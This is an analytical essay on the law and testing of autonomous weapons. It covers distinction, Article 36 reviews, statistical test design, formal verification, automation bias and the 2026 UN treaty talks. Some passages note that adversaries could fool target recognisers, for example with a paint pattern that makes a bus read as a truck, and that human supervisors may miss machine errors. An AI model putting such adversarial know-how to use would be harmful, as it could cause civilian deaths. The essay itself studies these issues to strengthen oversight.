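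The story also does not address recognising surrender, because the Arameans are already surrounded inside the city. It does distinguish sparing enemies from keeping them prisoner. Modern law makes a similar distinction. Under an expert manual on air warfare quoted by Jasutis and colleagues, a unit that cannot escort its captives to a camp must release them unharmed.

### The farmer, the driver and the person carrying a wounded man

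A surrendering soldier wants the enemy to notice that he has stopped fighting, but civilians who join the fighting often have strong reasons to hide it. Civilians who are just going about their work may not know that a weapon has them in view. In each case, nearly the same image can show someone the law protects or someone it allows an army to attack.

| What the camera shows | Protected if | Lawful target if | Fact that decides | Could a sensor see it? |
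|---|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer carrying a rifle | He is guarding his animals | He is on his way to ambush soldiers | What he means to use the rifle for | Not until he fires, and perhaps not then |
| A civilian driving a truck of shells | He is going from a factory to a port | He is supplying a gun crew at the front | Where the shells are going | Partly, from the route, but not what is inside |
| A person carrying a wounded fighter | He is a medic or a civilian | He is an ordinary soldier | Whether he belongs to the enemy's fighting forces | Partly, from a uniform or a red cross |

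Even if the farmer fires his rifle, he may not be joining the fighting, since he could be shooting at a wolf or at soldiers who are robbing his house. Under the ICRC's guidance on direct participation, he is a lawful target on the way to an ambush and on the way back, but he regains his protection once he has gone home and put the rifle away, unless he belongs to an armed group. If a drone finds him in his field the next morning with the same rifle, its picture may be identical to one from the night before. Following him all night could show whether he had gone home and put the rifle away, but a target profile that checks only for a man and a rifle would not detect this.

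Whether the driver is protected usually depends on his destination, but it can also depend on what he knows. Under the ICRC's guidance, a driver who doesn't know he is carrying a bomb is not taking a direct part in hostilities. Misjudging the driver has a different effect from misjudging the farmer, because the truck itself is normally a lawful target. A weapon that classified the truck correctly but ignored a protected driver would leave his death out of the proportionality judgement.

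Article 17 of Additional Protocol I allows civilians to collect and care for the wounded on their own initiative, and forbids harming anyone for doing so. This protects a civilian carrying a wounded fighter, even though he may look as if he is helping the enemy and in a sense is. He doesn't need to wear a red cross or any other emblem, so a weapon that spared only people wearing one would not spare him. If the carrier is an ordinary soldier, the enemy may attack him even while he carries a wounded comrade, but a drone with an explosive charge would probably also kill the wounded man, who may be out of the fight.

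## Testing the weapon and reviewing its legality

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". *The Legality of Autonomous Weapons Systems Under International Humanitarian Law* (Amoroso, 2025) points out that this wording lets a reviewer approve a weapon for some settings and reject it for others. A reviewer might approve the truck-hunting drone for use on a desert road that civilians can't reach, but reject it for the main road out of a town.

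Legal reviews used to focus mostly on a weapon's effects, such as whether a laser would permanently blind people. Reviewers could largely leave distinction to the soldier who aimed the weapon. Amoroso argues that reviewers of an autonomous weapon must also find out whether it can comply with distinction and proportionality in practice. The philosopher Nathan Wood places the duty of distinction on the people who use the weapon, not on the weapon itself, but those people would need the same evidence.

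### Who holds reviews, and what they publish

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but only a small minority are known to review weapons regularly, including Britain, Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany and Australia. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) reports that the United States has not joined but has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Amoroso lists Israel as another non-party that holds regular reviews, and notes that some lawyers infer from such practice that customary law obliges every state to review weapons.

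Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their findings, and they rarely do. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon stayed quiet through months of questions about how it was carrying out its new reviews of autonomous weapons. No state seems to have published a false-positive rate for civilians from a review of an autonomous weapon, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers measure one.

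### The American rules

Wood and Hamilton separate three American processes that people often call "review". Lawyers check whether soldiers could use a weapon lawfully. Senior officials check whether it meets the policy in Directive 3000.09. Testers establish what it can do, and the other two groups rely on much of the same evidence.

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The Department of Defense exempts some weapons, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects. The truck hunter would need both approvals. But the directive doesn't cover early research, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters, according to Breaking Defense. That phase can include field experiments.

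The 2023 version is probably still in force. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 set a deadline that fell on 3 September and, according to CSIS, ordered annual reviews after that. No replacement appears to have been published. Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 text as current on 23 September, and Lundgren and Wood cited it for the American definition in a draft dated 3 November.

The 2012 directive said that testing would "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the 2023 version says it will "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. Scharre (2023), a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will never make a mistake. But "sufficient" could mean almost anything until someone attaches a number to it, and the directive leaves officials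 to set the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) makes a similar complaint about the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that weapons must allow, since neither version specifies what level is appropriate or who decides.

### What a reviewer does

For the truck hunter, a thorough review would go through these steps:

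1. Fix the intended use. The reviewer writes down the target, the type of road, the hours, the weather and whether civilians will be present. The ICRC says a reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances of use, and must understand it well enough to predict what it will do in them. "Enemy trucks" would be too vague a description to test.

2. Derive test requirements from the law. The duty to spare civilian objects becomes a maximum false-positive rate for civilian trucks. The duty to spare people who surrender becomes a trial in which a driver climbs out with his hands up. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls for tests built on legal factors like these. The directive asks officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. For AI, it asks for testable requirements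 based on the Pentagon's ethical principles, such as "reliable" and "traceable", which are a long way from an error rate for civilian trucks.

3. Test the parts. Engineers test the camera, recogniser, tracking software, fuse and off switch separately. They can run the recogniser on thousands of recorded pictures in an afternoon, and if it fails they know which part to repair. But parts that work separately may fail together. For example, a recogniser that does well on sharp pictures may get only blurred ones when the drone turns.

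4. Test the whole weapon in realistic conditions. The directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". They must also stay within the time and area their operators intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Testers can fly the drone without its explosive charge over hired trucks and volunteers dressed as soldiers, farmers and refugees.

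5. Set limits on use. If the drone passed only in daylight, the approval should cover only daylight. These limits are useless unless the commander knows them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive requires training and doctrine to explain a weapon's limitations to its users.

6. Review again after changes to the weapon, its targets or the place where the army uses it.

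### How many civilians a test needs

Suppose the weapon encounters *n* civilians in a trial and marks none of them as targets. If its true false-positive rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out is:

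p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 encounters without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Where one adult in 50 is a fighter, the rate must be below 0.1% to give 95% certainty that a person identified as a fighter is one. To show that, testers need about 3,000 encounters without an error.

If the weapon makes one mistake, they have to count the ways of getting either no errors or one:

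(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

This gives *p* ≈ 4.74/*n*, so they need about 4,700 encounters. The table gives rounded figures for other cases.

| Errors in the trial | To show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 encounters | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

Testers have to choose the size of the trial in advance. If they plan to stop at 3,000 encounters when there have been no errors but continue to 4,700 when there has been one, a weapon with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% will pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a pass even more. If a company submits 14 versions, all with a true error rate of 0.1%, and their results are independent, at least one will probably get through 3,000 encounters without an error.

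The test can also reject weapons that meet the standard. A weapon with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, would complete 3,000 encounters without an error only about 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a weapon would need an error rate of about one in 58,000 encounters. Developers will therefore want larger trials that allow a few errors, but larger trials cost more.

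A weapon that never fires would pass a test that counts only attacks on civilians, so testers also have to check how often it detects lawful targets. This takes fewer trials, and about 460 would be enough to measure a detection rate of 95% to within two percentage points.

All these figures assume independent encounters. Thirty pictures of the same farmer in the same coat are close to one encounter. If 100 volunteers each walk past the drone 30 times, testers have 3,000 passes. But if errors depend entirely on the person, the testers have only 100 independent encounters, and the true error rate could be about 3%.

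The total can also hide how few members of a particular group were in the test. If only 30 of the 3,000 civilians were farmers with rifles, the error rate for those farmers could still be as high as about 10% even if the test found no errors, and they are probably the people in most danger.

### Why the trials must resemble the battlefield

The arithmetic applies only to civilians like those in the trial. Suppose the weapon wrongly marks 1% of civilians carrying something long and thin, such as a spade, and 0.02% of all other civilians. If 5% of the civilians in the trial carry such things, the overall error rate is about 0.07%, and the weapon meets the 0.1% requirement. In a village at harvest time, where 40% carry tools like these, the same software would wrongly mark about 0.41% of civilians. These figures are invented, but the error rate can change in this way whenever the mix of people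 differs from that in the trial.

Amoroso mentions reports that the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, can recognise signs of surrender. The gun watches the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, where there is hardly anyone whose gestures it could mistake for surrender. A good result there would be very weak evidence that it could do the same on a street where people might raise their hands to wave, carry a basket on their heads or shield their eyes.

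Testers can vary the conditions of the trials, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four kinds of weather, three distances and two seasons make 24 combinations, and 3,000 encounters in each would come to 72,000. Simulation is much cheaper and is useful for finding faults. But passing a simulation only shows that the weapon can handle the simulated world, so testers would still have to check that the simulated people and pictures are similar enough to real ones.

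An enemy can make test results less reliable by choosing what the weapon sees. Suppose one paint pattern in 10,000 makes the recogniser classify a bus as a military truck. A trial with 3,000 randomly painted buses has only about a 26% chance of including that pattern. But an enemy who discovers it can use it every day, so the average error rate from the trial would no longer predict how often the weapon misclassifies buses in use.

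An enemy might want the weapon to hit civilians. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause civilian deaths or friendly fire, so that allies would restrict or end American access to their bases and airspace. Testers can hire people to look for faults by attacking the software, as the directive's wording about adaptive adversaries seems to call for. If the attacks fail, testers know only that this team didn't find a fault in the time it had. They have no equivalent of the 3/*n* rule for bounding the chance that a cleverer enemy will find one later.

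### After a software update

Armies have good reason to keep retraining their software, since new pictures from the front can help it recognise the enemy's latest camouflage. But Wood and Hamilton warn that even small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in important ways that are hard to interpret. An update that helps the drone recognise muddy army trucks could also make it more likely to strike muddy farm trucks. The earlier 3,000 encounters were with the old version, so they can't show that the new one is safe.

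Engineers can rerun the recogniser on recordings of the old encounters, which takes hours instead of weeks. This is a fair test only if nobody has used the recordings to train or adjust the new version. After a few rounds of fixing the errors found this way, developers will have fitted the software to those recordings. The recordings also become outdated as the enemy changes its vehicles and clothing.

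The directive requires testing of any changes made after the first round of operational tests. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, targets, setting or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. A new enemy countermeasure could therefore trigger a review even if nobody has changed the code. It is less clear whether routine retraining would, because an engineer could call it minor. The ICRC's test is better here because it requires a new legal review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets, however small the change looks to its developers.

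Wood and Hamilton acknowledge that testing can take longer than a company needs to produce the next version. They propose that armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, at each company's discretion, so that review runs alongside development. An adviser might well catch a bad target profile before a company builds several versions around it. But advisers can't reduce the number of test encounters needed to show a low error rate, and companies with serious problems to hide might be less likely to accept them.

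A weapon that keeps learning after launch is even harder to test and review, because the version that strikes may not have existed during the tests. Lundgren and Wood think such weapons almost certainly can't go through the testing needed before an army could properly field them. The obvious precaution is to turn off the software's learning before the tests begin and install new versions only after testing them. This makes the weapon less adaptable, but the commander uses the same version that the reviewer assessed.

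### What formal verification can prove

Testing covers only the cases somebody tries. Formal verification is a mathematical method for proving that a program obeys a written specification in every case the specification covers. For the truck hunter, engineers might write:

fire → inside(x̂) ∧ t ≤ T

The drone may send the command to fire only if its estimate of the target's position, x̂, is inside a set boundary and the time, *t*, is no later than a limit, *T*. A verification program searches for a sequence of inputs that would make the drone break this rule. It either finds one, which shows engineers where the fault is, or proves that none exists, which test flights cannot do.

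However, the proof covers only the estimated position. If the enemy sends false satellite signals, the drone may miscalculate a truck's position by 3 kilometres and strike outside the boundary while still obeying the rule. Engineers can allow for ordinary errors. If the estimate is never wrong by more than *e* metres, and the code permits firing only when the estimated position is more than *e* metres inside the boundary, then the true position must also be inside. But this error limit is an assumption about receivers and jammers, so engineers have to support it with measurements, and an enemy can make it false.

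Engineers can also prove limited things about a recogniser. For example, they may be able to prove that no small change in the brightness of the pixels in a particular picture will alter the label the recogniser gives it, although that label may still be wrong.

Developers cannot prove by analyzing its code that the weapon will never strike a civilian truck. The specification would need to define "civilian" in terms of what the drone senses, and sometimes no such definition can exist. Suppose a truck full of families and a truck full of shells produce exactly the same camera image. A program that decides only from that image will either strike both trucks or spare both.

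| Claim | What the claim is about | How to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone never sends the command to fire when the estimated position is outside the boundary | The code | Formal proof |
| The estimated position is within 20 metres of the true one | The sensor | Measurements in conditions like those of use |
| The drone marks fewer than 0.1% of civilian trucks | Performance on a particular mix of trucks | Trials with enough independent encounters |
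| Every truck of this model inside the boundary is a military objective | The specification | Intelligence and legal judgement |

Arkin's ethical governor is a good candidate for formal verification because its rules are already logical statements. Engineers could prove that it always blocks a strike when the information it receives meets the conditions of one of its prohibitions, but they could not prove that the information is correct.

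### Should the weapon only have to beat soldiers?

Soldiers also attack the wrong people. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the crew believed it was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's system recorded it climbing. In August 2021, American forces watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls an American Ranger platoon that was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, but still argues for human judgement.

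Soldiers also misidentify their own side, even though they know what it looks like. Friendly fire killed 35 of the roughly 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War.

These cases show that people make terrible mistakes, but we can't calculate a false-positive rate from them because armies don't record how many civilians soldiers saw and correctly left alone. Armies may also wrongly list dead civilians as fighters. The *Vincennes* crew relied on a computerised combat system and the Kabul strike relied on drone video, so the errors weren't purely human.

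Testers could put soldiers through the same trials as the weapon. If soldiers wrongly marked 1% of civilians and the weapon 0.5%, testers would need nearly 5,000 encounters for the soldiers and as many for the weapon to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Soldiers in a trial are rested and know that nobody will shoot them, so they would probably do better than after 20 hours of fighting.

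The case for accepting a weapon that is better than soldiers at telling combatants from civilians is that it would save lives. If an army is going to attack anyway, and the weapon would kill 5 civilians where soldiers would kill 10, insisting on soldiers means 5 more civilians die. Machines also don't get tired or want revenge. Conroy thinks autonomous weapons could comply with the law better than people do if governments paid for the necessary work, but worries that governments aren't interested in doing so.

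This argument is strong when everything else stays the same, but often it won't. Cheap weapons let an army attack far more often. If the weapon has half the soldiers' error rate but encounters ten times as many civilians, it will kill five times as many by mistake as the soldiers would. Drones that run the same software have the same faults, so a thousand of them could make the same mistake on the same day. A drone that works properly will also carry out an order to attack a village, which a soldier might refuse.

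The legal standard is what the attacker could feasibly have done, not what the average soldier does. In the ICRC's view, the law may require an army to choose a different weapon that lets a person step in before the strike, if using it is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. A truck-hunting weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers could still fail this test if an operator with a video link would have seen children climbing into the back of the truck.

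## Keeping the rule by limiting where and against what the weapon is used

An artillery shell can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, but armies can use it lawfully because gunners choose where and when it lands. A commander can use an autonomous weapon in much the same way. If everything that could match the target profile in a certain place during certain hours is a lawful target, the commander can comply with the rule of distinction even though the weapon can't identify civilians.

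### What the law asks of other weapons

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues that critics expect autonomous weapons to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which the law requires of no other weapon. Rifles, grenades and bombs can't do this, and nobody thinks that makes them unlawful. The duty to distinguish belongs to the people who attack. For each weapon, a commander should ask what it does reliably, what it does badly, and whether its likely mistakes would harm civilians where he wants to use it.

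For example, some anti-tank weapons search for vehicles by sound or ground vibration, and may attack bulldozers or farm machinery. Wood thinks a commander could sometimes use one lawfully even where such machines are working, but only if destroying the tanks matters a great deal, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The ICRC would call the same attack indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes.

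Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Besides the soldiers, it usually contains five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, and an office building stands next door. Wood assumes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or send in a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises combat dress very well but weapons only fairly well. It will probably kill all the soldiers, and also three to five civilians because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

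Wood concludes that using the bomb instead of the drone would be illegal, because the attacker must choose the weapon that does the least harm to civilians. A critic might object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone picks them out and shoots them, which distinction forbids. Wood replies that in both cases the attacker aims at the command centre and knows that some civilians will die. In Wood's view, the drone can't attack anyone in the legal sense, because it is not an agent and carries out a process that a person started.

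The disagreement depends on what counts as an attack. Wood holds that the commander makes one attack, on a building. The ICRC says an attack occurs each time the weapon selects and strikes a particular person or object. On that view, shooting the cleaner is an attack on a civilian, and a commander who expected it can't treat it as incidental harm.

Wood's example shows that the ICRC's view could have an awkward result, ruling out the autonomous drone and leaving the army with the bomb, which kills more people. But Wood considers only these two weapons. A pilot flying the same quadcopter by video might see that the cleaner is holding a mop. If the army could feasibly use a piloted drone, the reasoning that favours the autonomous drone over the bomb would favour the piloted drone over both.

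### A submarine hunter and a drone in a town

Suppose a navy releases an underwater vehicle to patrol a strait for three days and attack any submarine whose sonar signature matches one enemy class. The ICRC thinks a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon like this, and very few civilians own submarines. The biggest remaining risk is probably that a neutral or friendly navy operates the same class. The commander can reduce this risk by choosing waters that those navies have agreed to avoid. Programmers can also make the weapon hold fire when a ship is nearby, or when the submarine has surfaced and its crew may be surrendering.

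States have regulated naval mines, a similar weapon, for more than a century. A 1907 treaty required certain contact mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, and restricted where and for what purpose navies could lay mines. These rules did not depend on a mine being able to recognise a passenger ship.

Suppose an army releases Wood's armed quadcopter over a town to kill enemy fighters wherever it finds them. There is no command centre to aim at, and Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits treating a town with several separate military objectives as a single target. The comparison with the bomb also fails, because bombing the whole town would be unlawful. The attack could discriminate only through the drone's choice of individuals.

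Wood thinks the drone could recognise uniforms in a war between regular armies, and says machines can already do this. He cites a 2016 think-tank report and a 2020 legal article. Better cameras may well make uniforms recognisable at close range, but the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar still considered the problem unsolved in 2025, and nobody has published an error rate that would justify releasing such a drone among civilians.

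Wood accepts that it is practically impossible for people or machines to tell fighters in ordinary clothes from civilians while nobody is fighting. He suggests that a cautious weapon would treat everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence of direct participation, such as someone pointing a rifle at friendly soldiers. A drone that followed this rule would guard soldiers rather than hunt for fighters. It would fail to identify a lookout or a man directing mortar fire by telephone, and it might still shoot a shopkeeper defending himself against soldiers who were robbing him.

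A drone that can't be used in a town doesn't refute Wood's argument, because he doesn't claim that every autonomous weapon is lawful everywhere. His argument is a good reply to anyone who would ban the submarine hunter because the drone would fail in a town. It is much less useful to an army that wants to fight in towns, where the limits on place and target that make the submarine hunter acceptable would rule out almost every use of the drone.

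Part of the argument could also weaken protection. Wood relies on a rule from the post-war trial of Wilhelm List and other German generals, under which courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available to him. A pilot strafing a trench owes the wounded less than an infantryman standing in it, because the pilot can't see who is hurt. If that reasoning covers autonomous weapons, an army could lighten its duties by buying drones with poor sensors. The duty to take all feasible precautions when choosing a weapon should prevent this, but only if somebody examines the purchase as well as the strike.

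### When the commander has to judge the target

The ICRC and Sari disagree about when an attacker has to finish deciding that a target is lawful. The ICRC holds that only people may make this decision, and that with an autonomous weapon they can make it only before activation, because nobody intervenes afterwards. The commander must therefore be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful. In symbols, for every object *x* in the area and every time *t* until the weapon stops working:

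match(x, t) → lawful(x, t)

Anything that could trigger the weapon at any point during the mission must be a lawful target at that moment. The commander must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, such as a road filling with refugees. The ICRC points to a 1996 agreement on landmines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply as soon as someone lays the mine.

Sari objects that target verification concerns the particular person or object to be attacked, and there isn't one yet when the weapon is activated. If only people may complete the verification, and they can't do so before there is a target, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some lawyers accept that conclusion, but the ICRC doesn't. Sari would instead drop the claim that machines may never make any part of a legal assessment. For example, a weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence is too low is already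 applying the presumption that a doubtful target is civilian.

On Sari's view the proportionality judgement has to wait as well, because it also depends on the actual target. He sees three ways to design for this:

- The weapon sends what it has found to a person, who makes the remaining judgements. This slows the attack and needs a working link.
- The weapon makes those judgements itself. Sari notes near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and that AI can't yet make the contextual judgements it needs.
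- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This demands less of the software, but the weapon will abandon many lawful attacks.

| | ICRC | Sari |
|---|---|---|
| When verification ends | At activation | When someone or something has confirmed the particular target |
| What the commander needs at launch | Good grounds to expect every possible strike to be lawful | A lawful category of target, and a reliable way to complete the remaining checks |
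| What the design needs | Predictable behaviour, and a way to stop the weapon or make it disable itself | Enough capability for the remaining checks, a link to a person, or a rule for breaking off |
| Use among civilians | Its proposed treaty would forbid it | Possible, if the weapon verifies well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm |

Sari is right that judging a category is different from judging a particular truck, but a commander can sometimes judge a whole set of objects without seeing any of them. If the ICRC's condition holds, every match is lawful and a final check would find no unlawful targets. But the condition is a prediction, and it may prove false an hour after launch.

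A last check helps only if it adds new information. The truck-hunting drone could confirm its match ten times and still not detect families inside the truck. Sari accepts that whether a machine may do the checking depends on how capable it is and where it operates, so for a simple drone both views lead to roughly the same limits. They differ over a much more capable weapon used where civilians live. Sari also argues that, other things being equal, people must do the checking if that is feasible and more reliable, but not if it would take so long that the military advantage would be lost.

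### The rules the ICRC proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty banning two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is any weapon whose workings and effects its users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This would probably include some weapons that learn after launch and some swarms. The second is any weapon designed or used to target people directly.

The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons within limits:

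- They could attack only military objectives by nature.
- They could operate only for a limited time, in a limited area, and for a limited number of strikes.
- They could operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off in time. Otherwise they would have to destroy or disable themselves.

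The submarine hunter could probably meet these rules in empty waters, but in a busy strait it would break the limit on civilian presence. The drone in the town would break the rules because it attacks people. The truck hunter would break them if it searched for requisitioned trucks, which are military objectives only because of how they are used. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon aimed at utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, and sees a high risk that similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians would trigger a strike.

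Simple arithmetic shows why time and area matter. Suppose civilian trucks that match the profile enter the drone's area at random, once every 100 hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives during a mission of *T* hours is:

1 − e^(−T/100)

That gives a chance of about 1% for a one-hour mission, 21% for a day and 81% for a week. If the traffic is evenly spread, doubling the area doubles the rate, and the chance over a day rises to 38%. The recognition software is the same in all these cases. Limiting the number of strikes doesn't change these chances, but it limits how many people can die before somebody notices the mistake.

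The ICRC models its proposal on older treaties. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, requiring measures such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states decided these rules weren't enough for mines set off by people and agreed to ban them in 1997, but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter smaller bombs, exempts weapons with fewer than ten bombs if each bomb detects and attacks a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. In both the 1997 and 2008 treaties, states judged machines triggered by objects easier to control than machines triggered by people.

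According to the ICRC, bans have worked best when states adopted them before anyone had used the weapon on the battlefield, as with blinding lasers. It may be too late to do this for autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC says its proposed ban reflects present practice, but the reported Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar suggests that restraint about using such weapons against people has started to weaken.

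### The case against a new treaty

Some delegations at the UN talks want a narrow definition because they fear that a broad treaty would restrict weapons that armies already use lawfully, according to the chair's summary of a 2025 session, quoted by Sari. For example, the limit on civilian presence, read literally, would forbid using an automatic missile interceptor to defend a city, although civilians might be much safer with it. Drafters could write an exception for defence against missiles, but the ICRC's list doesn't contain one.

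The Pentagon's directive instead relies on senior review and doesn't ban autonomous weapons as a class, so officials can change an approval as the software improves. A treaty is less flexible, but a government that judges its own weapons can relax its rules during a war. The ICRC also points out that states disagree about what limits existing law already imposes, so relying on that law leaves much unsettled.

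The ICRC's proposed rules would directly hamper Ukraine's military, because drones that can finish an attack alone are useful against jamming. The rules partly allow for this, since they require supervision only as far as feasible and accept self-destruction as a substitute. But they would still forbid a drone from searching for Russian soldiers by itself, even at a front line where almost no civilians remain. Ukraine could loosen its own reported ban on such attacks more easily than it could leave a treaty.

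A state at war also has to consider whether its enemy would obey the same treaty. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do. The same reluctance could easily defeat a ban on drones that hunt soldiers. Even if states rejected a ban for this reason, that would not show that the drones can recognise civilians or people who surrender. On present evidence, the case for banning autonomous attacks on people is much stronger than the case for keeping every autonomous weapon away from all civilians.

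### Whether a human supervisor would catch the mistakes

Human supervision would let a commander use a weapon in less restricted settings if people reliably stopped its mistakes, but psychologists have found that they often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The opposite fault, rejecting good advice because it came from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

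Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After answering, they usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

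In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages seem to be out of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when they counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

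The two groups hardly differed in algorithm aversion, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These rates may be less alarming than they look, because the number of rounds suggests that they include people who had nothing to change, since their first answer already agreed with the advice.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% versus 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so trusting it more didn't help the cadets. An officer who relies on test results needs them to be accurate, and a misleading report could harm a careful officer's decisions more than those of an officer who ignores it.

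The study's results are encouraging for training, but they can't show that training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered for the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, and the cadets already knew more about AI. They were also students identifying aircraft on a screen, and no lives depended on their answers.

The study is weaker evidence about supervising an autonomous weapon, because its participants were using a decision aid. They made their own identification before seeing the AI's advice, whereas a supervisor may first see a truck already labelled "target". The supervisor also has to interrupt a strike that will otherwise go ahead. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure failures to act when a machine gives no warning, which may be the most important kind of error for a supervisor. They also cite an earlier review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently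 accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, so supervisors may become less prepared for a weapon's errors as the weapon improves.

The supervisor's time is also limited. If one person supervises 20 drones and each finds a possible target every ten minutes, he has 30 seconds for each target, assuming they don't arrive together. With more drones or a jammed link, he may have no time at all. Even with enough time, he would see the same video as the software, so he would need other information, such as a report that people are leaving a village by that road.

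### The 2026 UN conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate agreements on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC had called for binding rules on them by the end of 2026. Four days before the November conference opened, expectations were already lower. Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* that states would discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument.

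States met in Geneva from 16 November and didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian, describes an all-night session that ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November without overcoming Russian objections. The conference adopted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might impose no legal obligations. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding. The newspaper dates the decision to 20 November, the last scheduled day.

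Most of the states taking part wanted more. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and the Guardian put the number above 100. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push and wanted a treaty negotiated within one year. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a few opponents can block a large majority.

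*UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the states that opposed a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny had also reported before the conference that Russia and the United States were trying to block binding rules. There is less evidence for Israel's position. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without these states, but it wouldn't bind some of the armed forces most likely to use the weapons.

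The expert group's draft of 5 June 2026 gives some idea of what the next two years of talks will cover. Sari reports that it would prohibit some autonomous weapons and require armed forces to follow existing law when using the rest. It calls for human judgement and control, but not constant direct control. The appropriate level would depend on the circumstances and what the weapon can do. Several delegations objected that this was too vague, that states understood it differently, or that it didn't clearly reflect existing law.

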